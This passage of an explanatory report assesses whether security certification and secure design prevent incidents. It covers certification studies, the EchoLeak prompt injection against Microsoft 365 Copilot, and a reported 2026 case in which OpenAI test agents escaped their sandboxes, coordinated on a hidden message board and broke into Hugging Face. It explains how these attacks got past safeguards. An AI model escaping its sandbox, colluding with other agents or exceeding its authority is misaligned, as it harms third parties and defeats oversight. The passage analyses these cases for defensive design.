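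In a separate article, Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 German companies about their motives for adopting the standard, its effects and the obstacles. All of the companies were certified, so there was no uncertified group for comparison. Özmen and colleagues studied 97 Finnish technology companies, 35 of them certified, but examined how companies advertise their certificates.

A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators addressed the question more directly by measuring technical security. Its author's NTNU page, *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard*, summarises the 2023 results as a significant positive effect of certification for small operators, an inconclusive effect for medium-sized operators and a negative effect for large operators. Small operators may benefit most from an outside structure because they have few security specialists of their own. Certification seems unlikely to make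 large operators less secure. Those with known weaknesses might be more likely to seek a certificate, which would produce the same pattern.

Larger samples don't settle whether good security management prevents breaches. S&P Global (2026) scored the information-security management of 11,765 listed companies and found that those disclosing one or more breaches scored higher on average than those that reported having none. Companies that disclosed nothing either way scored lowest. This may be because well-run companies notice more breaches, and because S&P Global gives no credit for measures a company keeps private, so open companies tend to score well.

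### Security measures at 993 Israeli companies

Companies often improve their security after an attack, and the best available study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, deals directly with this problem. It used a compulsory government survey in which companies reported in 2020 and 2021 which of 20 security measures they had and whether they had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months. A simple comparison suggested that companies with more measures had more incidents.

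Gandal and colleagues needed something other than a recent attack to explain why some companies had more security measures than others. They used official guidance from June 2017, which companies had had years to act on. All 993 companies in their sample knew about the guidance; 384 said they had fully implemented it, and 609 had done so partly or not at all.

The calculation is easiest to follow without the adjustments for size, industry and use of online services. Companies that had fully implemented the guidance had 15.8 measures on average, and 42 per cent reported an incident. The others had 14.7 measures, and 49 per cent reported one. Dividing the difference in incidents by the difference in measures gives

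(42 − 49) ÷ (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6.4,

or about six percentage points fewer incidents for each extra measure.

The full analysis gives a similar result. For large companies with high revenues that use cloud services, having 18 measures instead of 13 cut the estimated probability of an incident from 81 to 58 per cent. For the riskiest companies, adopting a full set of six basic measures cut it from 80 to 42 per cent. These were strong passwords, two-factor authentication, prompt updates, malware detection, encryption and software that its maker still supports.

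This method attributes the whole seven-point difference to a gap of about one security measure. That is right only if companies that followed the guidance were no better at security in other ways. They probably had more attentive managers and better-trained staff, in which case the calculation overstates the effect of the measures. "Incident" here also includes attempted attacks that someone had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the companies that had handled an incident reported any harm.

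Still, the study is reasonable evidence that ordinary security measures help, which indirectly supports a standard that makes companies choose and maintain them. It compares companies by their security measures, not by whether they are certified, so it isn't evidence about certification.

None of these studies isolates control 8.27 or covers AI systems. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual measures, and a company could adopt all six basic ones without principles for secure architecture. Their survey also predates the fuller 2022 guidance on 8.27. A claim that 8.27 prevents AI incidents therefore has to rest on reasoning about how the control works, not on measured results.

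### Breaches at certified companies in South Korea

South Korea's certification scheme, ISMS-P, is modelled on ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002. The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reports that about 10 per cent of the 263 certified companies had experienced data breaches and that none had lost its certificate. One of them, the online retailer Coupang, had exposed the details of 33.7 million customers.

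A certificate doesn't guarantee security, but judging whether certification helps requires comparing the 10 per cent figure with the breach rate at similar companies without certificates. If that rate were 20 per cent, the scheme would look effective. At 5 per cent it would look harmful, unless the certified companies had more data worth stealing.

South Korea's government concluded that its certification auditors relied too much on documents. The privacy regulator, PIPC, and the science ministry announced an overhaul of certification in December 2025 and set out the details in April 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, auditors will carry out technical tests on site, including penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Companies with poor basic safeguards must fix them before the main audit can begin, and regulators can revoke a certificate if a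 company doesn't correct serious problems in time.

The reform could also produce better evidence. It will make certification compulsory for companies above certain thresholds of revenue and personal data, with full implementation planned for 2027. Companies just above a threshold should be much like those just below it, except that they have to be certified. If researchers compare breaches in the two groups over several years, the result will depend much less on which companies choose to get certified.

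### EchoLeak

Records of AI incidents don't allow even weak comparisons of this kind, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble. But detailed accounts of individual incidents can show which part of a design failed.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot send out confidential data by emailing hidden instructions to an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability before the researchers published it, and no criminal is known to have used it, so it is evidence of a weakness in the product rather than of actual harm.

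Copilot had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Microsoft had guarded against this combination with a classifier that looked for prompt injections, software that removed certain links from answers, and a list of approved sites that restricted where Copilot could load content from, but one attack got past all of these safeguards.

Multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates, as if they failed independently, would have given a badly misleading estimate of this attack's chance of success. The researchers studied each safeguard and designed the attack to get past all of them, so each safeguard's record against ordinary attacks was a poor guide to whether it would stop this one.

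The list of approved sites was the most design-like of the three. It failed because it checked only the first place data was sent, and it allowed a Microsoft service that could pass the data on elsewhere. Willison had described theft through automatically loaded images two years earlier, so a stricter design was conceivable at the time. Microsoft could have blocked Copilot from loading outside content in any answer based on an outsider's email, although users would then have lost some legitimate images.

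### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents reached other companies' systems, though no outside attacker had instructed them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened while the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but they got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

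The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from a package service inside OpenAI's network. The service could reach the internet to download packages, and many sandboxes shared it. This arrangement lacked three properties that the incident made important:

- Network isolation: a sandbox could reach the internet indirectly, through a service that was connected to it.
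- Separation of shared services: agents working on separate tasks could exchange messages through the same service, so they pooled their discoveries and divided up the work.
- Authority no wider than the task: the service only had to supply packages, but agents could use it to reach other sites, and they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism covers the second of these. The retailer's training area could have the same weakness, because it takes its libraries from an internal store. If a program can make that store contact the internet, the training area isn't isolated. Engineers should copy approved libraries into the store in a separate step, and programs in the training area should have read-only access to it.

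The timing is good evidence that repairing faults is different from changing a design. Agents had been exchanging messages since May, and late that month an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it went down. The security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July agents had internet access again and had rebuilt their message board. The new service still stood between the sandboxes and the internet, and agents found other faults in it.

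Poor communication made this worse. OpenAI acknowledges that the people leading the response in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. A security management system is supposed to get such warnings to the people who can stop a test.

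The tests gave agents a reason to look for a way out. They included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents kept going when a task seemed impossible, and some began looking for the answers elsewhere. Test designers can reduce this pressure by rewarding agents for reporting that a task can't be done.

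### What OpenAI redesigned

OpenAI says it is moving programs that run untrusted code, including code written by models, into more isolated sandboxes. It has also built network controls so that breaking into one sandbox or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. These controls directly address the July failure, in which breaking into one shared service was enough. OpenAI also uses its own models to continually test the barriers with simulated attacks.

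OpenAI now requires software to monitor the private reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Alerts go to researchers and security engineers. The engineers are expected to pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

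OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar incident. OpenAI's announcement describes the new network controls but gives no test results for them.

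Outside scrutiny was also limited. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore isn't an independent check on the missed warnings in May or on the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network.

### Flawed, misconfigured and outgrown designs

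A company can draw the wrong lesson from an incident if it doesn't establish what kind of failure it was. A flawed design would fail even if engineers built and configured it perfectly. A misconfigured system has a sound design that someone didn't apply or set up correctly. An outgrown design was reasonable for earlier models but relied on an assumption that doesn't hold for a more capable one.

| What failed | Kind of failure | Suitable response |
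|---|---|---|
| Copilot could read outsiders' emails and private data, and load outside content | Flawed design | Remove one of the abilities or restrict it by the data's origin |
| Many sandboxes shared a service that was connected to the internet | Flawed design | Separate the service for each task and cut its outside connection |
| OpenAI didn't run its existing safeguards and monitors on these tests | Sound measures not applied | Make them a condition for starting a test |
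| A tested sandbox relied on a service with faults nobody knew about | Outgrown design | Assume that the model can find new faults, and add a second barrier |

The safeguards OpenAI left out were probably effective. In an evaluation built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and system prompt. OpenAI had left these out to measure what the models could do. That is a legitimate aim, but a test that removes the safeguards around a model's behaviour needs stronger barriers than usual around its sandbox.

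In another configuration case from the same incident, an agent took control of an application run by a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Modal said its platform and isolation weren't compromised. If so, the weakness was in what the customer had exposed, and redesigning the platform might not have helped.

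The tested sandbox is harder to classify, but it was an outgrown design that OpenAI had particular reason to doubt. OpenAI had validated it, and the agents combined several previously unknown faults, which an engineer who had only seen weaker models might reasonably have thought unlikely. But the tests were meant to measure how well models exploit software, so a designer should have expected the models to try to exploit the sandbox too.

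Companies usually consider new software or a new supplier a significant change that calls for a new risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001. After July 2026, putting a more capable model into an existing sandbox should count as one too, even if the sandbox's code is unchanged.

### Whether these incidents count against design

Critics can infer from these cases that secure design isn't enough. OpenAI intended its sandboxes to be isolated and had tested them, but they still failed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was a failure not only of security but equally of alignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers didn't intend. A model that finds new faults faster than engineers can remove them may eventually get past any barrier built from ordinary software.

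Supporters of secure design can reply that neither company had applied the designs they recommend, which is largely correct. Copilot didn't keep outsiders' text away from private data as CaMeL would, and OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service that had internet access. Both systems lacked properties that security engineers had recommended for decades, so their failure isn't evidence that those properties don't work.

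But this defence is too easy if supporters can use it after every incident, since an engineer can always name something that a failed system lacked. The claim needs a test stated in advance. OpenAI has now supplied one by saying that a single compromise should not give an agent unauthorised access to the internet. If an agent gets that access through one failed barrier, either the design doesn't prevent this or OpenAI hasn't applied the design everywhere, and investigators can find out which.

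The reply also leaves out why companies don't apply good designs. Microsoft wanted an assistant that could use everything in an employee's mailbox, and OpenAI wanted agents that could install software and work without interruption. A stricter design would have made both products less convenient. If even well-funded companies regularly accept weaker designs, a design that works only when people apply it strictly will prevent fewer incidents than its guarantees suggest.

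Google's experience with Android suggests a partial remedy. Its engineers got safer code from a language that also saved them time in review. The equivalent for agents would be a sandbox that starts with no outside connection and no shared services, so a team has to request each exception and someone has to approve it. An auditor could then read the list of exceptions and try to reach the internet from a sandbox and from every service it can use.
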